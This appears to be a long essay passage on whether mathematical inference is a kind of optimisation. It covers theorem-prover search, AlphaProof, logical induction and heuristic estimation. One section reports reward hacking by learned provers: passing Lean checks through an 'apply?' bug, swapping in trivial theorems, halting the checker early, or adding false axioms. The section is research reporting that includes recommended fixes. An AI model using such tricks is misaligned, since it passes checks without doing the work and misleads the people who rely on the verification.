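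Kowalski's search for the lowest-level proof is optimisation in the textbook sense. The feasible set contains all the proofs, and the objective function is their level. But people often want any proof, and Kowalski argued in *And-or Graphs, Theorem-proving Graphs and Bi-directional Search* against using the same method to find one. To be sure that no proof has a level below 12, a program has to deal with every candidate that scores below 12, and it develops equally promising ones side by side. He thought a search for any proof should look further ahead along fewer lines and favour derivations with few symbols, though he proposed no concrete alternative. All proofs are equally good in such a search, and the score matters only because it may lead to one sooner.

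Leading provers for first-order logic, such as E and Vampire, use the given-clause loop. The prover keeps one set of processed clauses and another of unprocessed ones. It picks the unprocessed clause with the best score (the "given clause"), draws every permitted inference between that clause and the processed ones, deletes redundant results, and adds the rest to the unprocessed set. It repeats this until it derives the empty clause. The score usually favours clauses with fewer symbols.

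Suppose the bus example has an additional, irrelevant premise, "if the bridge is closed, there are roadworks or a flood". To prove that the bus is late, the prover starts with four unprocessed clauses: p, "not q", "not p, or q", and "not p, or r, or s". Each clause's score is its number of parts, and ties go to the older clause.

| Given clause | New clauses |
|---|---|
| p | none |
| not q | none |
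| not p, or q | q; not p |
| q | the empty clause |

The prover finishes without ever selecting the clause about roadworks and floods. If it had selected long clauses first, it would have started with that one, and with realistic premises there would be many more such unnecessary steps. Either way, it would draw only valid inferences and reach the same result. The score affects only the order in which the prover selects clauses, and so how soon it finishes.

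A score can also prevent a prover from finishing. If the score favours clauses with fewer parts and there are infinitely many clauses with one part, the prover may never reach a clause with two. Kowalski proved that always taking the best candidate eventually reaches every derivation if only finitely many candidates rank as high as any given one. Many provers guard against the problem by mixing two criteria, for instance by taking the oldest clause instead of the lightest at every fifth pick.

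The small example also gives a mixed result on Flint's test of whether a process still reaches its target after a disturbance. If someone deletes q just after the prover derives it, the prover picks "not p" next, combines it with p and still reaches the empty clause. If someone deletes both q and "not p", the prover doesn't derive them again, because it has already compared the clauses they came from. It runs out of clauses and wrongly reports that there is no contradiction.

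### Provers that learn what to try

In all these programs, a person wrote the score. A learned prover acquires something like it through reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that similar attempts earn more on average. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

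AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the proofs. People usually build Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that transform the current goals. One tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into the goals P and Q. Others rewrite an equation or apply a theorem from Lean's library. In AlphaProof's search, a state is the list of open goals and available assumptions, and a move is a tactic.

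AlphaProof's neural network, which has 3 billion parameters, reads the proof state and outputs a policy, which is a selection of promising tactics, and a value, which estimates how much work remains. The search program tries the suggested tactics in Lean, gets new states back, and runs the network on those, building a tree of partial proofs. Where a tactic has split a goal into several, the tree records that the prover must solve all of them. Because AlphaProof stores states and can return to them, it is a clear case of what Demski calls selection.

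To decide where to look next, the search has to balance promising lines against neglected ones. AlphaProof adapts its method from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which picks the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after the move, and P is the weight the policy gives it. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of those visits that tried the move, and c is a constant. If c = 1 and two moves each have P = 0.5, then after 16 visits, 15 to a move with Q = 0.6 and one to a move with Q = 0.4, the scores are 0.725 and 1.4. The program therefore tries the second move, although its estimated value is lower.

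AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so a proof with fewer steps scores higher. Where a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. Splitting a goal into parts that need 3 and 8 further tactics scores −8, while splitting it into parts that need 5 and 6 scores −6, even though both add up to 11. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. Lean accepts either proof, so the rule is only a preference about how to work.

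The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. For the main stage of training, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, and trained its policy and value estimate on each success that Lean confirmed. Over the equivalent of about 80,000 days of work by a single TPU (Google's chip for machine learning), it solved a growing share of unseen problems and needed less search. With only 300 simulations (passes through the search tree) per problem, the final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for school students, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more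 search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the spot. It generates a large number of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them. Hubert and colleagues report these success rates on problems held back from training:

| Computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam undergraduate competition |
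|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, a language model supplied hundreds of candidate answers when a problem required an answer, and each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days.

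These results are the best evidence for the search view. The inference rules stayed the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from changes in what the system tried and how much computation it could use.

### Results from 2026

Other provers have since scored higher in competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), which surveys the field as of April, reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. A single year's competition is a small sample, and these scores aren't directly comparable with AlphaProof's figure for many years of Putnam problems. Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, combines tree search with a stage of informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each formalised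 solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model it hasn't released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so one can't calculate a success rate from these figures.

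Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but Lean seems to play a different part here than in AlphaProof, which uses it at every step. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, it said that a model had found the arguments first and formalised them afterwards, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

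Independent checking of the October release is far from complete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

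OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model. A long search over many candidates and one continuous attempt could produce the same manuscript, so the release is much better evidence that a machine can find new proofs than that it finds them by search.

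OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that a standard form of the satisfiability problem requires exponential time. Another is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet check it.

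### What training, search and proof each maximise

Someone who calls a learned prover an optimiser may be talking about its training, where the objective function is expected reward and the candidates are settings of the network's parameters. Many provers receive a reward of 1 if the checker accepts a proof and 0 if it doesn't, so their expected reward is their success rate on the training problems. AlphaProof's reward also depends on the length of the proof, so its training favours short proofs as well as frequent success. In both cases, training moves towards better parameters but isn't guaranteed to find the best ones.

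During a search, the parameters usually stay fixed and the program maximises a score for the next step. This score combines an estimate of the remaining work with a bonus for neglected moves. An estimate can be badly wrong about a particular problem, and it has limits that more training may not remove. (AlphaProof's extra practice on variants brings the two processes together, because the system changes its parameters in the middle of working on a problem.)

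Some provers don't search. Hubert and colleagues mention Baldur, an early system in which a language model writes a whole proof in one go. If such a system makes only one attempt, it never compares alternative proofs, and any optimisation took place during training. Its success rate doesn't establish whether a system trained this way must also have goals of its own.

The finished proof does not maximise anything. It does not record the estimates that guided the search, and the kernel would not use them if it did. The kernel checks only whether each step follows by a rule. Even when the search has found the shortest possible proof, its length has nothing to do with why the conclusion follows.

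### When the checker is satisfied and the theorem isn't proved

Training and search aim at acceptance by the checking software, which isn't quite the same as proving the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents a case in which the two differed. Lean has a tactic called "apply?" that searches the library for results that might help. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed this tactic to report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check, and without the usual warning about an unproved step. At least three published "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover built on a language model, relied on this bug. One was for a school competition problem and two were for Putnam problems.

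*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines another attempt by the smaller version of the same model, on a problem from the 1997 Putnam competition. The attempt looks like an ordinary proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion. The inductive step uses several legitimate tactics, which fail, and then falls back on "apply?". The file still compiles. The researchers found the fault when they had Lean list the axioms the result depended on. They call it a "potential exploit", and the caution is sensible because people also use "apply?" when they are stuck, so the model may have picked up the habit from human examples. But training that counts such a file as a success will strengthen the habit, wherever it came from.

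A prover can get past a careless check without exploiting a bug in Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists several tricks. The prover can replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name and prove that, include a command that makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, or add a false axiom, from which anything follows. In the last case every inference is valid, but the premises are not the ones the user intended. AlphaProof faced a similar risk because its software temporarily closes some goals with a placeholder axiom while it tests a tactic. Its designers restricted access to the axiom to discourage its use elsewhere, and the kernel checks the complete proof at the end.

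These cases support the view that training a prover is optimisation. If the objective function gives full reward to a proof with missing steps, the optimiser has no reason to prefer a complete one. If shorter proofs earn more, the incomplete proof may even score higher. No rule of logic failed in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cases, since the kernel hadn't approved the missing steps and the reward came from the software around it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends corrected versions of Lean, a routine check of the axioms used, and the strictest available verification in the reward.

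Stricter checking makes the reward reflect more accurately whether the formal statement has a proof, but it can't ensure that the formal statement or proof matches what somebody wrote in ordinary language. Such mismatches hardly mattered for AlphaProof's training, because a mistranslated problem is still a problem to practise on, but they matter a great deal when people use a Lean proof to confirm that a paper's proof is correct.

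In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the faulty proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so the theorem passed the check even though the argument they had asked about was wrong.

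Bastounis and colleagues found comparable mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a somewhat different method. They claim only that the Lean code can't certify the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

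## The view that mathematical belief aims at accuracy

Mathematicians hold firm views about many statements that nobody has proved. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives two examples: that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of pi in the long run. Unlike a search for a proof, which either succeeds or doesn't, a credence can be more or less accurate at any time. This suggests an objective for all mathematical inference, which is to make one's credences as accurate as possible. Proving a statement is then the special case in which the error in one credence falls to zero. The argument for this view is a reconstruction that applies scoring rules for forecasts to mathematics.

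### Scoring a credence

The Brier score of a credence q is (q − t)², where t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false.

Suppose that a statement has probability p of being true. The expected score of a credence q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected score is lowest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property is proper, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting a credence other than their own. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the distance between q and t, someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect a score of 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1, so they would do best by claiming to be certain.

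Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log q for a true statement and −log(1 − q) for a false one. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that this penalty has no upper limit as credence in a falsehood approaches certainty. The Brier score for a single statement never exceeds 1, so the two rules can rank people's accuracy differently. Suppose one person gives two true statements credences of 0.01 and 1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.3. The first person has the better Brier total (0.98 against 1.13), but the second has the better logarithmic total (about 2.8 against 4.6).

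Anyone can also achieve perfect accuracy by considering only easy questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 2. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this problem in training language models by giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. The logarithmic score would not reliably provide this incentive. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, whereas a certainly wrong answer, offered with zero confidence, would earn 0.

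### A distant digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example of a fact that one can learn by thinking, without any new observation. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic already settles but the reasoner hasn't worked out, such as whether that digit is a 7.

A reasoner who can't compute the digit, and who treats the ten possibilities as equally likely, has ten statements to consider, one for each possible digit. Here are the expected Brier scores for some choices of credence:

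| Credences | Expected score per statement |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for each digit | 0.09 |
| 0.5 for each digit | 0.25 |
| 1 for a favourite digit, 0 for the others | 0.18 |
| 1 for the correct digit after computing it, 0 for the others | 0 |

The first figure, 0.09, is the expected score, 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1². In this case the actual average is also 0.09 whatever the digit is, because the one true statement scores 0.81 and each of the nine false ones scores 0.01. By the formula for expected scores, no other credences do better without computing the digit, but computing it removes the error.

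The digit is fixed, so the probabilities in this calculation have to come from the reasoner's limitations. *Beyond Binary Rewards* makes the same point about a model's answer. Once given, the answer is definitely right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be unsure which. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) likewise attributes intermediate probabilities for deducible statements to limited computing resources.

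### Whose expectation, and under what limits

Without limits on computation, the best credences are 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. This optimum is well defined, but it gives a reasoner no method for reaching it. For example, someone told to believe exactly the truths of arithmetic still wouldn't know whether to try induction on the next problem.

No machine can reach this optimum either, even when it is relaxed considerably. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask not for the truth about every statement but only for probabilities that add up correctly for incompatible statements and that give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. They prove that no algorithm computes such probabilities. The best available procedure produces one guess after another for each statement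 and eventually settles on a value, without ever indicating how close it is. Mercier and colleagues think that, for finite beings, this is no more useful than a quantity that arithmetic can't define at all.

Limiting computing time doesn't by itself make accuracy a useful objective. For any single statement, either a very short program that prints 1 or a very short program that prints 0 is perfectly accurate. For any finite list of statements, some table contains all the right answers. But the reasoner doesn't know which program or table is the right one. To make the objective useful, one has to score a method on more questions than any table can hold, or take the expectation from the point of view of someone who doesn't know the answers.

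Expected error should not be calculated from the reasoner's own credences, because minimising it would then give the reasoner no reason to change their mind. Under a proper scoring rule, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score best. Someone who gives credence 0.7 to the digit being a 7 expects a score of 0.21 on that statement and expects every other credence to do worse. An observer who thinks the ten digits equally likely expects the same credence to score (0.7 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.45.

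The observer could reply that about a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s. But this is a fact about a large class of digits, and somebody has to choose the class and decide how much computation a competing method may use. (Adding up scores over many statements also raises the question of whether one may accept a false belief in exchange for many true ones.) The scoring rule determines how to measure an error only after somebody has made these choices, so the choices determine nearly everything the objective implies about reasoning.

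### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approach the problem through betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. This standard is too strict for mathematics. If a reasoner gives a 10% probability to an uncomputed digit being 7, a bookmaker who has worked out that it is 7 can pay the reasoner 10 cents for a bet that is sure to return a dollar. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the reasoner would need logical omniscience, the idealised condition of already believing everything that follows from its beliefs. Philosophers and statisticians have known of this difficulty since at least 1950.

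Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by admitting only bettors with limited computing time and limited money to lose. They imagine a market that runs for infinitely many days. Each day, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved statements. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner publishes a price for each statement, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. The reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices.

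Each trader is a program that outputs a daily rule for how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce the rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

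Before all the answers are known, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the statements proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all such assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a process whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

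For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. Once the proof is on the list, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day, while its possible losses are limited to what it spent before the proof appeared.

A trader can also make money on statements that are never proved. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and that a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this indefinitely. The criterion therefore requires credences in related statements to be consistent with each other, even when no proof settles the statements individually.

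### Finding prices that leave nothing to gain

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion, whatever computable deductive process supplies the theorems. The main step is to find prices that stop a single trader from profiting. Take any set of prices, see how many shares the trader would buy or sell, and adjust each price like this:

new price = old price + number of shares bought,

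where selling counts as buying a negative number, and any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. A fixed point is a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of $1 and sells only at a price of zero, so it can't make a profit whichever statements are true.

Suppose the trader deals in one statement and buys 0.6 − x shares when the price is x dollars. It buys below 60 cents, sells above that and does nothing at 60 cents, which is the fixed point. If it instead always buys half a share, the fixed point is $1, the most a share can be worth.

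With many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The theorem says that any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself maps some point to itself, so traders have to respond continuously to prices. This requirement also deals with the paradox of a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would trade at every price, but a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

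Because Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the fixed point, the algorithm tries lists of fractional prices one by one until it finds a list that limits the trader's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every assignment. Over all days, the trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or one dollar.

To protect against every efficient trader, the algorithm combines them into one "trading firm". On day n, the firm includes the first n traders on an endless list, with less weight for those further down. It includes versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader needs to risk. It scales down any trade that could take a version's losses beyond its budget. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if any efficient trader exploited the prices, the firm would exploit them too. But the algorithm sets its prices so that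 the firm never gains more than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits them.

### What a logical inductor learns, and when

The criterion has surprisingly strong consequences, which are proved by showing that if the credences lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them. Suppose the credence in a statement kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back. A trader could buy one share whenever the credence was low and sell it when the credence was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. Every credence must therefore converge. Similar arguments show that the limits obey the laws of probability, with credence 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute.

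A logical inductor can also recognise a pattern before it has proofs of the individual cases. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program. Even if that proof won't appear until much later, the inductor's credence on day n in the nth such statement approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

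The pi example also gives the expected result. Take an endless series of statements that particular digits of pi, spaced enormously far apart, are 7s. Suppose that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subseries in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the credence in the nth statement on day n approaches 0.1, and the average Brier score over the series approaches 0.09, the minimum in the earlier calculation. This time the result follows from the long-run frequency and the limit on computing time, so nobody has to assume that some reasoner considers the digits equally likely. But mathematicians haven't proved the supposition about efficient rules, or even that 7s make up a tenth of all the digits of pi.

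Logical inductors are also calibrated, which means roughly that about 80% of the statements they give a credence near 0.8 are true in the long run, provided the frequency settles down. Calibration isn't the same as accuracy. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can cheat by giving 0.8 to statements it is sure of, which raises the success rate of its 0.8 predictions. The Brier score would penalise this by 0.04 for each true statement. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger result, that no efficient method finds a lasting bias in the credences on any series where the frequency of truth settles down.

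These results don't show how long a reader would have to wait, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate this in general. Suppose one could calculate, for every statement and every threshold below 1, a day after which the statement's credence would remain above that threshold if it was a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the statement and, at the same time, for a threshold whose calculated day is followed by a day on which the credence is too low. One of these searches would always succeed, because the credence in an unprovable statement never converges to 1. This would decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible for axioms strong enough to describe computer programs.

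The algorithm's running time is just as discouraging, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that one can compute only in the limit, and their objection also applies to a logical inductor's final credences. But some patterns in its credences become reasonable before the limit, although nobody can say when.

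### Whether meeting the criterion is maximising anything

The logical induction criterion divides sequences of credences into those that some efficient trader exploits and those that none does, without ranking one logical inductor above another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. It could therefore be altered to give credence 0.99 to "1 + 1 = 3" for its first billion days and still meet the criterion, despite a very poor Brier score over that period. Finding a sequence that meets the criterion is an optimisation problem only in name, under Boyd and Vandenberghe's convention of giving such problems an objective function that is zero everywhere.

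Logical inductors can't be ranked by the largest profit that any efficient trader could make, because traders can make the same trade on any scale. If a provable statement ever costs 90 cents, a trader who buys ten shares gains $1 and one who buys a million gains $100,000. Each trader's profit is finite, so neither exploits the market, but there is no largest profit to compare. Any market that ever underprices a theorem has this problem, whether or not it is a logical inductor.

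Someone who regards reasoning as optimisation could look instead at how the algorithm finds its prices. On each day it tries to make the firm's greatest possible gain small. For the trader that buys 0.6 − x shares at price x, the greatest possible gain is

(0.6 − x)(1 − x) if x is at most 0.6, and x(x − 0.6) if x is greater.

The trader's greatest possible gain is 5 cents at a price of 50 cents, 7 cents at 70 cents, and zero at 60 cents. In general, this gain can't be negative, because some assignment makes everything the trader buys true and everything it sells false. At the fixed point, it is exactly zero. Finding the day's prices is therefore an optimisation problem in the textbook sense, with an objective function that ranks the candidates, and the algorithm solves it to within 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

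The reply is correct as mathematics, but the quantity being minimised isn't the error in anyone's credences. In the example, 60 cents is the best price whether the statement is true or false. The calculation includes assignments that contradict theorems already on the list, so this step alone would set a price of 60 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" if the firm stopped trading at that price. The theorems affect prices through the traders' budgets, because traders who bet against them run out of money while successful ones can bet more. This changes what the firm would buy on later days. The objective function therefore changes each day, and it depends partly on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed. Minimising these functions in turn produces accurate credences in the long run, but it doesn't minimise the total error over any given period.

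Flint's definition of an optimising system fits better. If somebody overwrote the algorithm's prices for a thousand days and then let it carry on, the firm could make only a limited profit on those days and less than a dollar in total on all the others. The process would therefore still be a logical inductor. Its credences would still converge, and each theorem would end up with credence 1. The prover in the bus example, by contrast, could permanently miss a contradiction if someone deleted two of its clauses.

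### Estimates that change as arguments arrive

A logical inductor learns largely from the track record of similar statements. Wu calls this kind of reasoning inductive, and contrasts it with deductive estimation, which works from the structure of the thing being estimated. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has inductive support because it has been checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Wu gives a deductive argument for the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/log N. If one treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(log N)² such pairs up to N, which grows without limit. The argument isn't a proof, because nobody has justified the assumption of independence.

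In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed looking for a general algorithm that handles such arguments. The algorithm would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and output an estimate of the expression's value. It would treat parts of the expression as independent until given an argument that they were connected. Like a proof checker, it would rely on people or other programs to supply the arguments.

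*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the task of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each of the twenty digits is 4.5 on average, so the first estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is the exact answer.

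New arguments don't always bring an estimate this close. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, which must satisfy 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 boxes). Treating all 27 as independent gives about 0.00003, which is absurd because valid grids exist. Counting the ways to fill the boxes exactly, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The second estimate accounts for more of the structure and is better, but nothing in the calculation shows that the error is this large. Wu accepts that deductive estimates often have no provable limit on their error.

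To say what a good estimator would be like, Christiano and colleagues list properties it should have. It should respect proofs, so if an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate must be too. Its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. And it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | A) for the estimate of Y given the arguments A, and let B be some of the arguments in A. One version of the last requirement, "iterated estimation", is

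G(G(Y | A) | B) = G(Y | B).

In the square root example, someone whose estimate is 90 before seeing the proof about the first digit should expect it to be 90, on average, afterwards. If they expected it to rise, they should raise it already. A more elaborate version, "error orthogonality", requires that none of the estimator's other estimates from some or all of the same arguments help to predict its error.

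These conditions require consistency but don't supply a quantity to minimise. An estimator that never changed its estimates could satisfy iterated estimation, although it would fail to respect proofs. Christiano and colleagues also worry that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation artificially, by treating expressions about its own output as a special case.

They therefore try a more objective approach, which looks at errors over a chosen distribution of expressions. For a given predictor X, an estimator f is accurate if the average of

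(Y − f(Y)) × X

over the distribution is zero. If X is always 1, this says that the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. For an estimator built as a weighted sum of several predictors, being accurate with respect to all of them is exactly the condition for the smallest average squared error that any such sum can have. In this restricted setting, then, deductive estimation does have an objective function. It is a close relative of the Brier score, which is the squared error for quantities that can only be 0 or 1. As with the digit of pi, however, somebody first has to choose the distribution of questions, and here also the predictors.

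Even with those choices made, reaching the minimum can be too hard. Christiano and colleagues study the expected product of several random quantities that jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. They prove that computing an accurate weighted-sum estimator for this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a set of propositional statements. They conjecture that every other kind of accurate estimator is intractable too. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but whether they are feasible in general is unknown. Nobody has yet found an objective for deductive estimation as a whole. Wu, writing five months later, still defines deductive reasoning only informally, because heuristic reasoning has no suitable formalisation.

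## The view that inference follows rules and maximises nothing

Modus ponens allows someone to infer "the bus is late" from "the bridge is closed" and "if the bridge is closed, the bus is late". The step needs no other justification, and the person doesn't consult a score before taking it. On the view that inference is rule-following, all deduction works this way. Goals and costs may explain why a person is reasoning about buses, or why they stop, but they play no part in the inference. Philosophers have argued at length about one part of the case for this view, the part about accepting a false belief to gain several true ones. The other parts, about permission, disturbance and rewriting, are reconstructions that combine standard facts about logic with Flint's and Demski's accounts of optimisation.

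### Permission and ranking

The rules of inference allow many different steps from the same premises and do not rank them. Validity also has no degrees, so an argument with one possible counterexample is as invalid as an argument with a million.

Giving every valid step a score of 1 and every invalid step a score of 0 would only restate the rules in numbers. The scores would give a reasoner no reason to choose one valid step over another. The rules also don't require anyone to take a step. A person who finds that their beliefs entail something absurd may drop one of the beliefs instead of accepting the absurdity, and the rules don't determine which one to drop.

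One reply is that an optimisation problem can include such rules as constraints. Suppose the candidates are lists of lines, and the constraints are that every line must be a premise or follow from earlier lines by a rule, and that the last line must be the statement to be proved. Finding the candidate with the fewest lines is then an optimisation problem, much like Kowalski's search for the lowest-level proof, and the rules are unchanged.

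The constraints have to be absolute for this to work. If each unsupported line instead added a penalty of 10 to the length, a valid proof of 14 lines would score 14, but the conclusion written down alone, with no support, would score 11 and count as the shorter proof. A penalty of 100 would be enough for this theorem but not for one whose shortest proof has 200 lines. For any given length, some theorem's shortest proof is longer, so no finite penalty is enough for every theorem.

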